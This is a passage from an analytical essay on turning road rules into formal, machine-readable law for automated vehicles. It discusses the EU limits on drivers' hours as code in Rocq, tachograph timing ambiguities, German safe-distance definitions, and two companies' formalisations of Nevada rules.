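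Finally, the law must be consistent, so that it never makes the same act both legal and illegal, and satisfiable, so that people can obey it. Even a simple rule, such as Nevada's on turn signals, can be impossible to obey in some situations. In a business or residential district, a driver must signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet before turning. A driver who turns right into a short street and has to turn left out of it 60 feet later can't signal left for the required distance. People signal for as long as they can, but a car whose software treated the rule as absolute would have to avoid the street or get stuck in it.

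Satisfiability is a weak guarantee. Jespersen and colleagues formalised three provisions on drivers' hours, and they note that an empty record, in which nobody drives or does anything else, is enough to show that people can comply with all three. The proof is valid, but a law that banned driving would pass the same test. A more useful requirement for road law would be that there is a lawful way to complete every ordinary journey. Drafters could test for this by running many typical trips through the formal rules, which would probably soon reveal the problem with the short street in Nevada.

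### Proposals for formal road rules

The best-known call for road authorities to publish rules as code is *Governing Transport in the Algorithmic Age* (2019), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body attached to the OECD. The report starts from the premise that a programmer or the software itself, rather than the lawmaker, now has to interpret transport rules before a machine can follow them. Germany and Austria, for example, told drone operators to stay away from densely built-up areas without defining those areas or providing a detailed map of them. Companies were also building digital maps of traffic rules from signs and road markings, but if the map and the sign disagreed, the sign nearly always prevailed.

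The Forum therefore proposed that authorities supply an authoritative digital version of the rules of the road, ideally as a single "street code" for each place. Its summary for governments recommends that they "convert analogue regulations into machine-readable code", which could mean anything from tagged text to executable rules. One of the Forum's precedents is Washington, DC, where the law on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has the same standing as the paper version. Putting a statute on GitHub makes its amendments easy to trace but doesn't make it executable.

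The more ambitious part of the proposal is "compliance by design", in which vehicles take the official rules as hard constraints and so can't break them. The Forum admits that this is controversial, and gives the example of a self-driving coach that crosses a border into a country with different rules built into its vehicles. The report cites New Zealand's finding that not all legislation suits machines, and it discusses rules for people and machines together. A commentary in Worldcrunch therefore overstated the proposal when it described the report as a plan to write law in program code instead of words, with opaque formulas displacing parliament. But the commentary raises a good practical problem. A car might have to pull aside for an ambulance when the only free space is beside a fire hydrant, where it may not stop. If the hard constraints had no order of priority, the car would have no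 lawful move.

In Britain, the developer Five AI wanted a Digital Highway Code, a version for automated vehicles of the official guide for road users. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2018), which advise on law reform, considered the idea in a consultation from November 2018 to February 2019. According to Out-Law News' *Driverless cars*, the commissions thought that such a code "may be desirable" but would be "extremely difficult to produce", because the rules are complex and have a huge variety of unwritten interpretations and exceptions.

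The Scottish Law Commission's analysis records 93 respondents to a question about how regulators and developers could make road rules precise enough for software. Of these, 41 argued for closer collaboration, four argued against it, and the other 48 discussed the code itself. The company Five AI wanted the code to state what a vehicle must achieve but not how. It might set a maximum risk of harming a pedestrian without prescribing how to calculate that risk. This leaves room for new engineering, but it also leaves the hardest part of formalisation to each company. Two developers could both follow the code and still disagree about whether a manoeuvre is allowed, because they model pedestrian behaviour differently.

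Another respondent, Driverless Futures, cited Rule 163 of the Highway Code, which tells motorists to give vulnerable road users space when overtaking. An automated vehicle needs a specific distance, perhaps one that varies with the circumstances, and Driverless Futures argued that choosing it necessarily involves value judgments. Cycling and pedestrian groups asked for fixed distances. Insurers wanted a single set of rules for people and machines, because separate ones could confuse other road users.

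John Parkin, a transport professor, thought that manufacturers should show that they comply with the existing rules and that the state should not pay for a digital rule book. The carmakers' trade association worried that an official code could help latecomers and disadvantage firms that had already spent huge sums on teaching machines to interpret the rules. But that objection also supports having a code, because if each firm's reading of public law is a valuable private asset, the public is paying for the same translation several times over.

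The two Commissions made a more modest proposal in their final report, which Highways News' *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022) dates to 26 January 2022. Recommendation 31, in the list the UK government later reproduced, is for a forum on how road rules and guidance such as the Highway Code should apply to automated driving. A forum can settle disputed interpretations one at a time while the Highway Code stays in prose.

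Singapore had already gone further by publishing Technical Reference 68 (TR 68), a detailed set of provisions for developers of automated vehicles, in 2019. TR 68 includes a method for deciding which existing road rules make sense for a machine. For instance, the rule that a driver must check the rear-view mirror before changing lanes doesn't apply, since an automated vehicle has other ways to see behind it. Another part restates some of the rules more formally so that developers can implement them. The road rules for human drivers stay the same. In effect, Singapore took the descriptive approach but had a public body do part of the translation once, for everybody. This is less than the Forum's street code, and it avoids most of the difficulty that worried the Law Commissions, because a rule that is hard to state formally can be left out of TR 68.

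### What formal drafting solves and what it moves

The best argument for the prescriptive approach is that the formal text can't misstate the law, because it is the law. When existing law is translated, mistakes can get through the comparison by eye that Sergot and colleagues had to rely on. Wiles accepted all three of GPT-4's faulty translations in January 2024 and noticed the errors only while preparing the 2026 paper.

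Drafters who write a law formally can still misstate what the legislature wanted. If they measure the overtaking gap from the side of the car when members meant the mirror, the wrong distance becomes law. A mistranslation of an existing statute is easier to fix because it can be checked against the original. The legislature must surely also publish a plain-language version of a formally drafted law for cyclists and drivers, and then, as with translation, there are two texts that may disagree.

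An official translation like Singapore's spares companies much of the duplicated work of translating the rules themselves, without changing the statute. Whoever formalizes the law, a large part of the work is defining terms. DAPRECO, a formal version of the EU's data protection law, contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 definitions, so definitions make up nearly two thirds of its rules. A legislature that drafts formally has to do all of this work before the law takes effect, and Wiles notes that few people are fluent in both law and logic. It also has to settle every case in advance, whereas a statute that says "reasonable" leaves courts to settle only the cases that people bring to them.

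Both approaches are good at exposing drafting errors, because anyone who tries to formalise a rule soon finds its gaps. A drafter who discovers Nevada's short-street problem before the vote can fix it by adding five words to the bill. Somebody who discovers it later, while programming a car, can report it but, until the law changes, must choose between an absurd rule and an unauthorised exception. Parallel drafting lets the legislature fix such errors before the vote while keeping the enacted law in prose. That makes it a better choice for new road rules than fully formal statutes, at least until somebody has tried those on a real road code.

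Democratic control is harder to judge. Under the descriptive approach, programmers settle questions that the legislature left open, and hardly anybody sees them do it. Formal drafting lets members of the legislature see and debate those choices, but members who can't read the formal text may vote for something that only its drafters understand. Jespersen and colleagues raise this problem when they consider going further and making the algorithm itself the law, an option they don't develop. They concede that far more people can read text than code, but answer that few people understand legal jargon either. This reply is only partly convincing, because thousands of lawyers can explain legal jargon to a client or a member of parliament, and far fewer people could explain a page of formal logic.

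Diver adds that a restricted language can shape policy, because drafters will favour what they can express in it. This could happen with rules on overtaking cyclists, where a drafting team may prefer a fixed 1.5 metres to "a safe distance" because it is easier to formalise. Yet 1.5 metres may be more than a cyclist needs from a car at walking pace in a narrow lane, and too little from a lorry at 90 km/h. The team could write a formula that varies with speed and vehicle size, but they would have to justify every number in it. Legislators sometimes choose vague words because they can't agree on the numbers, and using a formal language doesn't resolve that disagreement.

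Heather Bradshaw-Martin, one of the British respondents and a former software developer, suggested that developers should codify the current rules for automated vehicles before anyone changes the law. That order makes sense because the attempt would produce a list of places where the rules are unclear or impossible to follow. The legislature could then decide which of them to settle precisely and which to leave to the courts.

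## A worked example: the EU limit on driving time

Programmers have already tried something like the exercise Heather Bradshaw-Martin proposed on the EU's limits on how long truck and bus drivers may drive. They turned existing rules in ordinary language into software and found places where the wording gives no single answer. The limits exist to keep tired people off the road, so they will matter little to a truck with nobody driving it. But few road rules are closer to arithmetic, and the one on daily driving is only two sentences long.

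### The regulation and the tachograph

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) sets the limits. It replaced a 1985 regulation whose broad terms had made uniform enforcement difficult, and its preamble states the aim of clearer and simpler rules. Inspectors get their evidence from the tachograph, an onboard device that records the vehicle's movement and the driver's activity. The driver inserts a personal card, and the device labels each minute as driving, other work, availability (being on call to drive) or rest. The rules now apply to more than heavy trucks. Continental (2025), which makes tachographs, lists vans over 2.5 tonnes among the affected vehicles if they carry goods across borders for payment.

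The records show what a driver was doing minute by minute. *Discovering and Explaining Driver Behaviour under HoS Regulations* (2023) reproduces a log from January 2017 in which a driver drove for four minutes, took a 39-minute break, drove for one more minute and then did eight minutes of other work. Two months of records contain 87,840 labelled minutes (Müller and Joosten, *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, 2023). Nobody could check that many by hand at the roadside, so inspectors use software to search the files for violations.

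### From two sentences to a function

Article 6(1) begins with "The daily driving time shall not exceed nine hours." Its other sentence lets a driver extend this to at most ten hours, no more than twice a week. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) expresses the article as a function in Gallina, the language of the proof-checking program Rocq (formerly Coq). The function takes a list, `w`, of one driver's daily driving times over a week and returns true if the driver complied and false otherwise.

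If a driver drove for 10, 9, 10, 8 and 9 hours from Monday to Friday, `w` is the list of those five numbers. Driving time may not exceed ten hours on any day, even an extended one. The function checks this with `all is_leq_10 w`, where `is_leq_10` tests whether a number is 10 or less and `all` requires every number in the list to pass.

The limit of two extensions becomes `count is_gt_9 w <= 2`, where `count is_gt_9 w` is the number of days with more than nine hours of driving. The nine-hour limit that opens the article is now used only to identify extended days. This is correct, because driving for more than nine hours breaks the article only on the third such day or if the driver also exceeds ten hours.

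With explanatory comments added between the starred brackets, the whole function looks like this:

```
Definition article6_1 (w : list time) : bool :=
  is_weeklyDP w ==>         (* if w is a valid driving week, then *)
    all is_leq_10 w         (* no day is longer than 10 hours *)
    && count is_gt_9 w <= 2. (* and at most two are longer than 9 *)
```

The top line names the function and gives the types of its input and output. A type is a label for a kind of data. For example, `list time` is a list of durations, and `bool` is a value that is either true or false. Gallina rejects a program that supplies a single duration where the function needs a list, but it would not detect minutes supplied instead of hours if both were whole numbers.

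These lines are also incomplete, because `time` and the tests have to be defined elsewhere. One of the tests, `is_weeklyDP`, checks that the list is a sequence of daily driving times from one week. Guintchev and colleagues assume in their example that `time` means whole hours, although they note that minutes would suit the regulation better.

### Running the function

The table shows the results for three invented weeks, with the last one calculated in two ways.

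| Hours driven each day | Days over 10 hours | Days over 9 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 10, 8, 9 | 0 | 2 | true (lawful) |
| 10, 9, 10, 8, 10 | 0 | 3 | false (unlawful) |
| 10, 9½, 10, 8, 9 | 0 | 3 | false (unlawful) |
| 10, 9½, 10, 8, 9, rounded down to whole hours | 0 | 2 | true (lawful) |

A day of nine and a half hours uses up an extension just as a ten-hour day does. It would be lawful on its own, but this week also has two ten-hour days. If `time` means whole hours, the function can't accept 9½, so somebody has to round it. Rounding down turns this week into the lawful one at the top of the table. If the programmer uses minutes instead, the list becomes 600, 570, 600, 480 and 540, the tests compare each number with 600 and 540, and the function detects the violation.

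Rounding up would give the right verdict for this article, because both its limits are whole hours and any day over nine hours rounds up to at least ten. It fails for other parts of the regulation, such as the limit of 90 hours of driving in two consecutive weeks. Eleven days of 8 hours and 10 minutes add up to 89 hours and 50 minutes, which is lawful, but rounding each day up to nine hours gives 99 hours.

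The "if" at the start of the function causes a different problem. Suppose a faulty download merges two weeks into a list of twelve days, each with 14 hours of driving. The list is not a valid week, so `is_weeklyDP` should return false. But in logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. A is false here, so the whole function returns true and classifies twelve 14-hour days as lawful.

This is harmless as mathematics, since the formula restricts only lists that are weeks. But it is a mistake to read every "true" as "the driver complies", which is how Guintchev and colleagues explain the output. A driver with a corrupted record could then do better than one with an accurate record. Replacing the "if" with "and" would cause the opposite mistake, because the function would return "unlawful" for a damaged card. It would be safer to check validity separately and allow three answers: lawful,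 unlawful and unusable record.

### What counts as driving, a day and a week

The function takes daily totals as input, but a tachograph file contains minute-by-minute records. Müller and Joosten work from those records. Their version of the article uses a stopwatch for driving time and a counter that resets each week. Somebody still has to decide which minutes count as driving time, when a new day starts and when to reset the counter.

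The regulation defines driving time as the driving that the tachograph recorded or that the driver entered by hand. Legal driving time therefore depends on how the tachograph classifies each minute. Joosten and García Montoya examine the two rules for this in the device's technical specification in *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024). A minute counts as driving if the minutes immediately before and after it both do, even if the truck was standing still. Otherwise, it is recorded as the longest unbroken activity within it.

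Under these rules, an hour in a queue can count as an hour of driving or as no driving, depending on when each minute starts. A truck might repeatedly move for 31 seconds and then stand for 29. If each minute starts when the truck moves off, every minute counts as driving. If each minute starts 27 seconds into a movement, it contains the last 4 seconds of that movement, the 29-second stop and the first 27 seconds of the next movement. The stop is longer than either period of movement, so no minute counts as driving.

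No real queue is that regular, but the 27 seconds match a difference between two ways computers count time. Computers often store a time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Some counts include leap seconds, which timekeepers occasionally add to official time, but the common count, UNIX time, leaves them out. By 2022 the two were 27 seconds apart, so programs that divide them into minutes can start their minutes at different moments. According to *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, the choice between official time and UNIX time can change the recorded driving time by about 8%, which is more than 40 minutes for a driver close to nine hours.

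"Daily" is also a technical term. The daily driving time is all the driving between the end of one daily rest and the start of the next, or between a daily rest and a weekly one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC* (2016), which contains the tachograph's technical specification, defines a "calendar day" that runs from midnight to midnight. A programmer who used that definition for Article 6(1) would split a night shift in two. Five and a half hours of driving before midnight and five after it would count as two short days, although together they exceed the ten-hour maximum.

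Because rest marks the end of a day, one minute of rest can determine whether a driver has broken the limit. Even a reduced daily rest must normally last at least nine hours. Suppose a driver drives for eight hours, rests for eight hours and 59 minutes, and drives for another eight hours. Read literally, the definition makes this one daily driving time of 16 hours. With one more minute of rest, it would be two lawful days. Guintchev and colleagues also point out that, on a strict reading, new drivers have no daily driving time at all, because no rest period came before their first shift. An inspector would ignore that reading, but a programmer has to write the sensible one into the code.

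Some of the answers are in other documents. The EU's Court of Justice has defined the "daily working period" as starting when the driver switches on the tachograph after a daily or weekly rest. The EU told inspectors in its 2014 tachograph regulation to read the rules in the light of that judgment. A programmer working only from the text of Regulation 561/2006 would not find this definition.

The regulation defines a week as running from 00:00 on Monday to 24:00 on Sunday. But tachographs record Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is two hours behind Warsaw in summer. If a truck leaves Warsaw at 1 a.m. on a Monday in July, its tachograph records the departure as 11 p.m. on Sunday, in the previous week. The regulation also uses "weekly" for rest periods, and *When logic lays down the law* points out that this could mean once in each calendar week or once in any 168 hours.

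The regulation also doesn't determine which week a shift belongs to when it starts on Sunday evening and ends on Monday morning. Guintchev and colleagues consider this the most serious problem with the article. Suppose a driver has already driven for ten hours on two days that week, and then drives a ten-hour shift that runs through Sunday midnight. If the shift belongs to the old week, it is the third extension and the driver has broken the law. If it belongs to the new week, the driver has complied, as long as no more than one other day that week goes over nine hours. An inspector who stops the truck on Monday can't know that yet. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* reports that programs for reading tachograph files differ in which week they assign such a shift to, so in effect they apply different laws.

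Some gaps deserve less concern. Guintchev and colleagues worry about a negative leap second, which would remove the last second of a Sunday. "24:00 on Sunday" would then never occur, and a program that applied the rule very literally might extend the week to the following Sunday. Timekeepers have never removed a second, and a competent programmer would avoid the problem without consulting anyone. The choice of week for the Sunday shift deserves more concern because either choice is reasonable and drivers' fines depend on it.

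Member states may temporarily relax the limits in an emergency, including the nine-hour limit. *Temporary exceptions submitted by EU and third countries under Article 14*, published by the Portuguese road hauliers' association ANTRAM, shows that Portugal raised the limit from nine hours to 11 from 6 to 18 February 2024, after stoppages in road freight in Spain and France. An earlier list from Bulgaria's Road Transport Administration (2021) shows that Austria did the same after heavy rain, but only for drivers in disaster relief. In both cases, the published function would wrongly report an 11-hour day as a violation. Enforcement software has to look up the limit by date, place and type of work, and a programmer has to decide what happens to the ten-hour extension when the ordinary limit is already 11.

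### Disputed fines

To show that these calculations have already led to disputes, Guintchev and colleagues cite judgments from a police court in Cambrai, France (2017), an administrative court in Valladolid, Spain (2019), and a local court in Cologne, Germany (2019). They do not give the outcomes, but Joosten (2022), in *Legal certified software through proof assistants*, reports that the Valladolid court decided against a fine because the software involved lacked official approval (homologation). That ruling is therefore not evidence that the program misread Article 6(1). As cited, the Cambrai and Cologne judgments show only that disputes about these rules reach the courts.

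Broader evidence of errors comes from people with an interest in the problem. Joosten's group at the University of Barcelona produced a poster with Formal Vindications and Guretruck, companies that work with it on verified software for road transport. They cite 22 documented cases in which software errors caused damage in this field, and 31 in which people had to correct automatic decisions that had led to fines. They also complain that outsiders can't check the tachograph software because its source code is secret. The same group produced most of the published analysis of this regulation. Its examples of ambiguity are easy to check against the text, but the error counts don't show how common wrong fines are, because there is no total number of fines to compare them with.

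Courts can also reject tachograph evidence when the calculation isn't in dispute. Trans.INFO (2026) reports that in June a court in Brindisi, Italy, annulled a truck driver's speeding fine that police had based on tachograph data. The court stressed that the device is mainly for verifying driving and rest times, not a general tool for enforcing speed limits. A record good enough to check compliance with one road rule may therefore not be accepted as proof that a driver broke another.

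### What a proof can and cannot establish

The Barcelona group's answer to faulty software is formal verification, which Catala's designers also relied on. Here this means proving that the software for processing tachograph files meets its specification, a formal statement of the rule such as `article6_1`. Testing can only try some of the possible weeks, because five working days with anything from 0 to 600 minutes of driving on each give about 78 trillion combinations. A proof can show that the program's result matches the specification's for every possible input.

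Such proofs can be very long and are easy to get wrong, so a proof assistant, such as Rocq, checks every step. People still have to trust the proof assistant, but it is a fairly small program that its developers have debugged over decades, and it can check proofs about many different legal programs. Guintchev and colleagues add that writing the proof forces people to analyse the software closely, and that they usually find many bugs as they do so. None of this is possible if the only specification is a paragraph of English, because a proof needs exact statements of both the specification and the software.

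According to the Fundació Bosch i Gimpera, the university's technology-transfer foundation, the group also proves in constructive logic that an algorithm with the required properties exists. The researchers then extract the algorithm from the proof, together with a certificate that it meets the specification. They started with a part of the problem they thought had no legal difficulties, a library of programs that convert dates into counts of seconds and add durations to them.

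The foundation expects the finished software to eliminate wrongful fines caused by bugs. That is a fair claim if "bug" means a departure from the specification, but a specification can itself be wrong. If it measures driving in whole hours and rounds down, a program that does the same is provably correct, yet it will wrongly pass the driver with two ten-hour days and one of nine and a half. One could also prove that the published function returns "true" for every malformed week. Guintchev and colleagues acknowledge that the question of whether a specification matches its authors' intention "cannot be solved by mathematical means". The proof also does not cover the sensor that detects whether the truck is moving.

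Proofs can still help people find mistakes in a specification. Joosten suggests stating legal principles formally and proving that the specification respects them. One such principle might be that extra driving never makes an unlawful week lawful. This can't be proved for the published function. A week with three ten-hour days is unlawful, but the function returns "true" if the driver adds so many more ten-hour days that the list is no longer a valid week. Trying to prove the principle would expose the faulty "if". But somebody has to think of the principle first, and no obvious principle determines which week a Sunday-night shift belongs to. The EU's legislators or courts would have to decide that.

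## Turning legal words into measurable conditions

The EU's driving-time rule includes numbers, but many rules of the road don't, so anyone formalising them has to define words such as "safe", "yield" or "enough" in terms of measurable conditions. The usual method is to break a rule into terms, define each term using simpler ones, and stop when every remaining term refers to something a sensor can detect or a map can show. A German project has applied this method to most of the rules for highway driving. However, separate teams applying it to the same rule don't reliably get the same result.

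### From a sentence to sensor readings

Section 4 of Germany's road code, the StVO, generally requires drivers to keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. Lukas Westhofen and four colleagues at the German Aerospace Center used this rule as their main example when describing the highway project. Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022).

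The team picked out the terms that needed a definition: "distance", "preceding", "vehicle", "generally", "large enough" and "stopping behind". Lawyers defined them, and the definitions contained further terms. Even "distance" had to be defined as spatial, since the word can also refer to time or social relations. The tree below shows a simplified definition of "large enough", with notes on where a car might get each value.

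```
distance is large enough
  distance between the vehicles        (radar, lidar or camera)
  stopping distance of the rear vehicle
    speed                              (wheel sensors)
    reaction time                      (chosen in advance)
    braking distance
      speed
      road surface, tyres, weather     (partly known)
  braking distance of the front vehicle
    speed                              (radar)
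    how hard it can brake              (assumed)
```

Westhofen and colleagues arranged their terms in two layers. The lower layer is an ontology of things such as "vehicle" and relations such as "in front of". They assumed that a car's sensors and software could recognise all of these, and called them observable entities. The upper layer contains terms built from the lower ones, such as "large enough distance". A formal rule can use terms from both layers. Some rules also need temporal logic to state how long a condition lasts.

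### Calculating a safe distance

The inequality behind the safe-distance rule comes from school physics. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. The rear driver also covers some ground before braking, equal to the speed multiplied by the reaction time *t*. If *d* is the gap at the moment the front car brakes, the rear car stops behind it when

```
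d + v_front² / (2 × a_front)  >  v_rear × t + v_rear² / (2 × a_rear)
```

The left side is the distance from where the rear car's front bumper started to where the back of the front car ends up. The right side is how far the rear car travels.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 108 km/h, which is 30 metres per second. The rear driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car travels 30 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, or 105 in all. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the gap must be more than 48.75 metres.

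That figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows for the same speed.

| Reaction time | Front car brakes at | Rear car brakes at | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 48.75 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 33.75 m |
| 1 s (wet road) | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 67.5 m |

A car 40 metres behind another complies on two of these rows and breaks the rule on the other two. Its sensors can measure the gap and both speeds, but they can't measure how hard the car in front can brake until it does so, so somebody has to choose a value for that. The lawyers on the German project could only partly define the minimum stopping distance, because it depends on road surface, tyre type, weather and temperature.

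The lawyers' definition refers to the driver's reaction time, which raises a different problem because an automated vehicle has no driver in that sense. If the delay in its software counts instead, a car that reacts in half a second may lawfully follow 15 metres closer than a person who takes a full second. That makes physical sense, but it gives two vehicles in the same lane different legal distances, and many people would argue that everyone should follow the same rule.

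The inequality is also slightly too lenient in some cases, because it compares only the places where the cars come to rest. Suppose the front car is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the rear car is travelling at 30, reacts after one second and brakes at 8. The inequality gives a minimum gap of 36.25 metres. But the cars are closest after four and a half seconds, when both are still moving at 2 metres per second, and avoiding contact then requires an initial gap of 36.5 metres. A rear car that started 36.4 metres behind would pass the test but hit the car in front. A careful programmer would therefore check the gap throughout the braking.

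### Two definitions for one word

The hardest word in the German rule is "generally". It allows for exceptions, such as vehicles driving in a convoy or traffic moving off after a wait. Nobody can list every exception in advance, and Westhofen and colleagues take the word as a sign that lawmakers intended somebody to decide case by case.

Their solution was to define such terms twice. One version of the rule reports compliance only when it is certain, and the other reports a violation only when that is certain. In plain words, the pair for the safe-distance rule looks like this:

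```
certainly kept:
  for every pair of vehicles, one ahead of the other,
  if neither is in a convoy,
  then the distance is large enough

certainly broken:
  there is a pair of vehicles, one ahead of the other,
  and neither is in a convoy,
  and the speed is above 10 m/s,
  and the distance is not large enough
```

The compliance test covers every situation where the rule might apply, so it excludes only vehicles in a convoy. The violation test covers only situations where the rule definitely applies, so it leaves out vehicles travelling at or below 10 metres per second (36 km/h), which may be pulling away from a queue.

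| Situation | Certainly kept? | Certainly broken? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large enough gap at 30 m/s | yes | no | kept |
| Gap too small at 30 m/s, no convoy | no | yes | broken |
| Gap too small at 30 m/s, in a convoy | yes | no | kept |
| Gap too small at 5 m/s, no convoy | no | no | undecided |

The car in the bottom row might be setting off from a queue, which the law excuses, or tailgating in slow traffic, which it probably doesn't. The formal rule leaves that for a person to decide. The same technique can handle uncertainty about braking. If reasonable assumptions put the required gap anywhere from 30 to 48.75 metres, a gap of 40 metres is undecided.

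An engineer designing a car can aim for behaviour that is certainly lawful and treat undecided cases as failures. A police force or regulator accusing a company of breaking the law would use the stricter proof of violation. Together, the two tests give upper and lower bounds on how often a fleet violates the rules. If 10,000 episodes of following another car include 9,700 where the rule was certainly kept and 40 where it was certainly broken, the true violation rate is between 0.4% and 3%. This range shows uncertainty that a single figure would hide, but it might be too wide to tell whether a vehicle meets a standard such as Britain's "acceptably low risk".

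Writing two definitions also makes some mistakes detectable. If a programmer forgets the convoy in the violation test and leaves only the speed, a convoy travelling closely at 20 metres per second would count as both certainly keeping the rule and certainly breaking it. Software needs no information about traffic to find such contradictions, because it only has to search for a situation that meets both definitions.

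The technique doesn't clarify a vague word, and it can be abused. A pair of definitions that left every case undecided would never give a wrong verdict, but it would be useless. Anyone who publishes such definitions should therefore also report how much ordinary driving they leave undecided. Westhofen and colleagues give no figure for this.

### Results from the German highway project

The German Aerospace Center worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and BTC Embedded Systems, which makes testing software. The partners identified over 160 rules in the StVO that matter on a highway and formalised 111 of them, or 69%. Another 26% only define terms, which the team covered in its two layers. About 4% are explanations, and the few others set priorities between rules.

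Those rules needed more than 600 terms. Half were observable entities, and the other half needed definitions. Fewer than 60 terms, under a tenth of the total, were left with incomplete definitions, but rules share terms, so one incomplete definition can affect several rules. Only 62% of the 111 formalised rules (about 69) were complete. Each of the others depended on at least one term that the team could define only partly or not at all.

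Only about half of the incomplete terms were vague legal concepts, so open texture explains only some of the gaps. Westhofen and colleagues call a concept vague if nobody can say exactly whether it applies, even with perfect information about the situation. "Generally" is vague in this sense, but the braking distance on a particular wet road is not, because it has a definite value even when the car lacks the data to calculate it. Better sensors and road data can reduce uncertainty about braking distance, but not the vagueness of "generally".

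Engineers may forget about the weather when they define stopping distance. If they remember it, the car's rain sensor may give an unreliable reading. Even with a good reading, the car can only estimate how slippery the road is, perhaps as a range of probabilities. Westhofen and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of uncertainty because they need different remedies, and only the first is a mistake in the formal rule.

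The team tested 26 of the rules in simulation. Engineers wrote a monitor for each rule by hand, matched the legal terms to the simulator's data, and ran scenarios in which a vehicle either followed or broke the rule. This is a fair test of the monitors but a weak test of whether the rules would work on a road, because a simulator provides the exact position of every vehicle. Highways are also the easier part of the road code, with few junctions and hardly any pedestrians or cyclists.

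Scott McLachlan and colleagues broke down British road rules in a similar way, then tested how well the systems in real cars followed them in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021). Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues, who studied Queensland's overtaking rules, report that McLachlan's method covered 23 rules but object that it works only for simple ones, such as those on traffic lights, seat belts and speed limits. Overtaking is harder because the Queensland rules use expressions like "can safely overtake" and "a clear view", and whether a view is clear depends on the speed of a car that may not yet be visible.

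### The congruence problem

A formal rule can be complete and still cover the wrong situations. Westhofen and colleagues call this the congruence problem. A lawyer's interpretation and the system's are congruent if the same situations count as lawful under both and the same situations count as violations under both.

They make this precise with an idea that C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards published in 1923. A word, or symbol, calls up a concept in somebody's mind, and the concept picks out things in the world, which are its referents. Two people can use the same word with different concepts and so mean different things by it without noticing. In the formal version, each party has a function *C* that assigns to every word *s* the set of things it refers to. The lawyer and the system are congruent if

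```
C_lawyer(s) = C_system(s)     for every word s that both use
```

A lawyer may use "vehicle" to include cars, lorries and rail vehicles, while a car's perception software may recognise fewer types because an engineer trained it only on pictures of ordinary road traffic. Both the lawyer and the engineer would approve the formal rule that a car must keep its distance from a preceding vehicle, because the wording is right. The car could then follow a tram too closely, and the monitor wouldn't report it because the software hadn't recognised the tram as a vehicle.

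Such differences can arise at any handover. A lawyer interprets the statute for an engineer who writes requirements, and the engineer's text goes to programmers, to test designers and eventually to the authority that approves the car. Suppliers may build some of the parts. Westhofen and colleagues found it difficult to agree on terms even in their own small teams, and expect it to be harder between companies. They recommend recording every definition and where it came from, so that if a test car drives too close to a tram, someone can trace the fault to the training images.

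Their main remedy is the layered method. If the lawyer and the engineer agree on what "distance", "preceding" and "vehicle" refer to, they should also agree on "distance to the preceding vehicle", because the meaning of the phrase follows from the meanings of its parts. This is sensible, but it depends on agreement about the most basic terms, where the definitions stop and an engineer simply assumes that the car can recognise a vehicle. The method also treats the legal side as a single party, though Westhofen and colleagues admit that legal experts may disagree and set the matter aside. If two lawyers would judge the 40-metre gap differently, the system has no single set to match.

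They aim to maximise the cases in which a lawyer would agree when the system judges driving to be lawful, though they don't expect perfect agreement. Errors in the other direction, where the system rejects driving that a lawyer would accept, are less serious but still cause problems. For example, a car that keeps an excessive distance on a busy motorway encourages other drivers to cut in, and then has to fall back again.

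Having lawyers read the finished code is an obvious safeguard, and *Catala* (2021), the paper on the programming language for tax and benefits law, gives some evidence of how well it works. French lawyers were given a two-hour introduction and then shown a piece of American tax law next to its code, which contained a deliberate error. Seven lawyers said that the code matched the law exactly, and two of these spotted the error. The paper calls the results very encouraging for such a short course. They are less encouraging for safety, since most of the lawyers who approved the code missed the error. However, the lawyers didn't know American tax law, and those who worked regularly with both the statute and the language would presumably do better.

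### Two companies and two Nevada rules

The German project had one team, so it can't show whether another team would have reached the same definitions. A 2022 experiment tested this. Motional, which ran an automated vehicle service in Nevada, and Kontrol, which makes software for checking vehicles against road rules, independently formalised the same two Nevada rules. The rule on yielding requires judgement, while the rule on turn signals specifies distances in feet.

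The teams used a shared template that required each rule's purpose and source, the conditions under which it applies, and a logical statement of when a vehicle keeps or breaks it. They could also add a measure of how serious a violation is, such as miles per hour above a limit, so that a car that can't fully comply could choose the least serious violation.

Motional and Kontrol used similar mathematics, especially to express positions and times, but they differed over what the rules meant. Motional looked for the purpose of each rule and wrote a version that satisfied both the purpose and the text, which made it broader and stricter than a literal reading of the law. Kontrol stayed as close to the wording as possible and assumed that other sections of the law would cover whatever a given section left out. For example, the Nevada rule sets a minimum distance for signalling but no maximum,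 so Kontrol included no maximum. Motional took one from other sources, perhaps because other road users can't tell where a car will turn if it signals too far ahead.

Both approaches are defensible, and lawyers argue about the same choice. They also suit the two companies' products. Motional was specifying how a car should drive well, which involves more than obeying the law. Kontrol wanted to check vehicles while they were moving, so it favoured rules a computer could evaluate quickly from the information available at that moment.

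### What counts as yielding

The yielding rule requires a driver at an intersection to give way to a vehicle that has already entered it from a different highway. To formalise this, a team has to determine which of two vehicles must yield. That is easy if one is already in the intersection and the other is still approaching, but much harder if they arrive together, or if one is close and slow and the other is far away and fast.

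The team also has to define the area that the yielding car must keep clear. A strict version of the rule would include the whole intersection, and a more lenient one only the patch of road where the two paths cross. Suppose car B has the right of way and has passed the patch but needs another two seconds to leave the intersection. If car A enters during those two seconds, it violates the strict version but not the lenient one. Most drivers would see nothing wrong with A's move, but if B had stopped just beyond the patch because of a queue, A might have ended up blocking the intersection.

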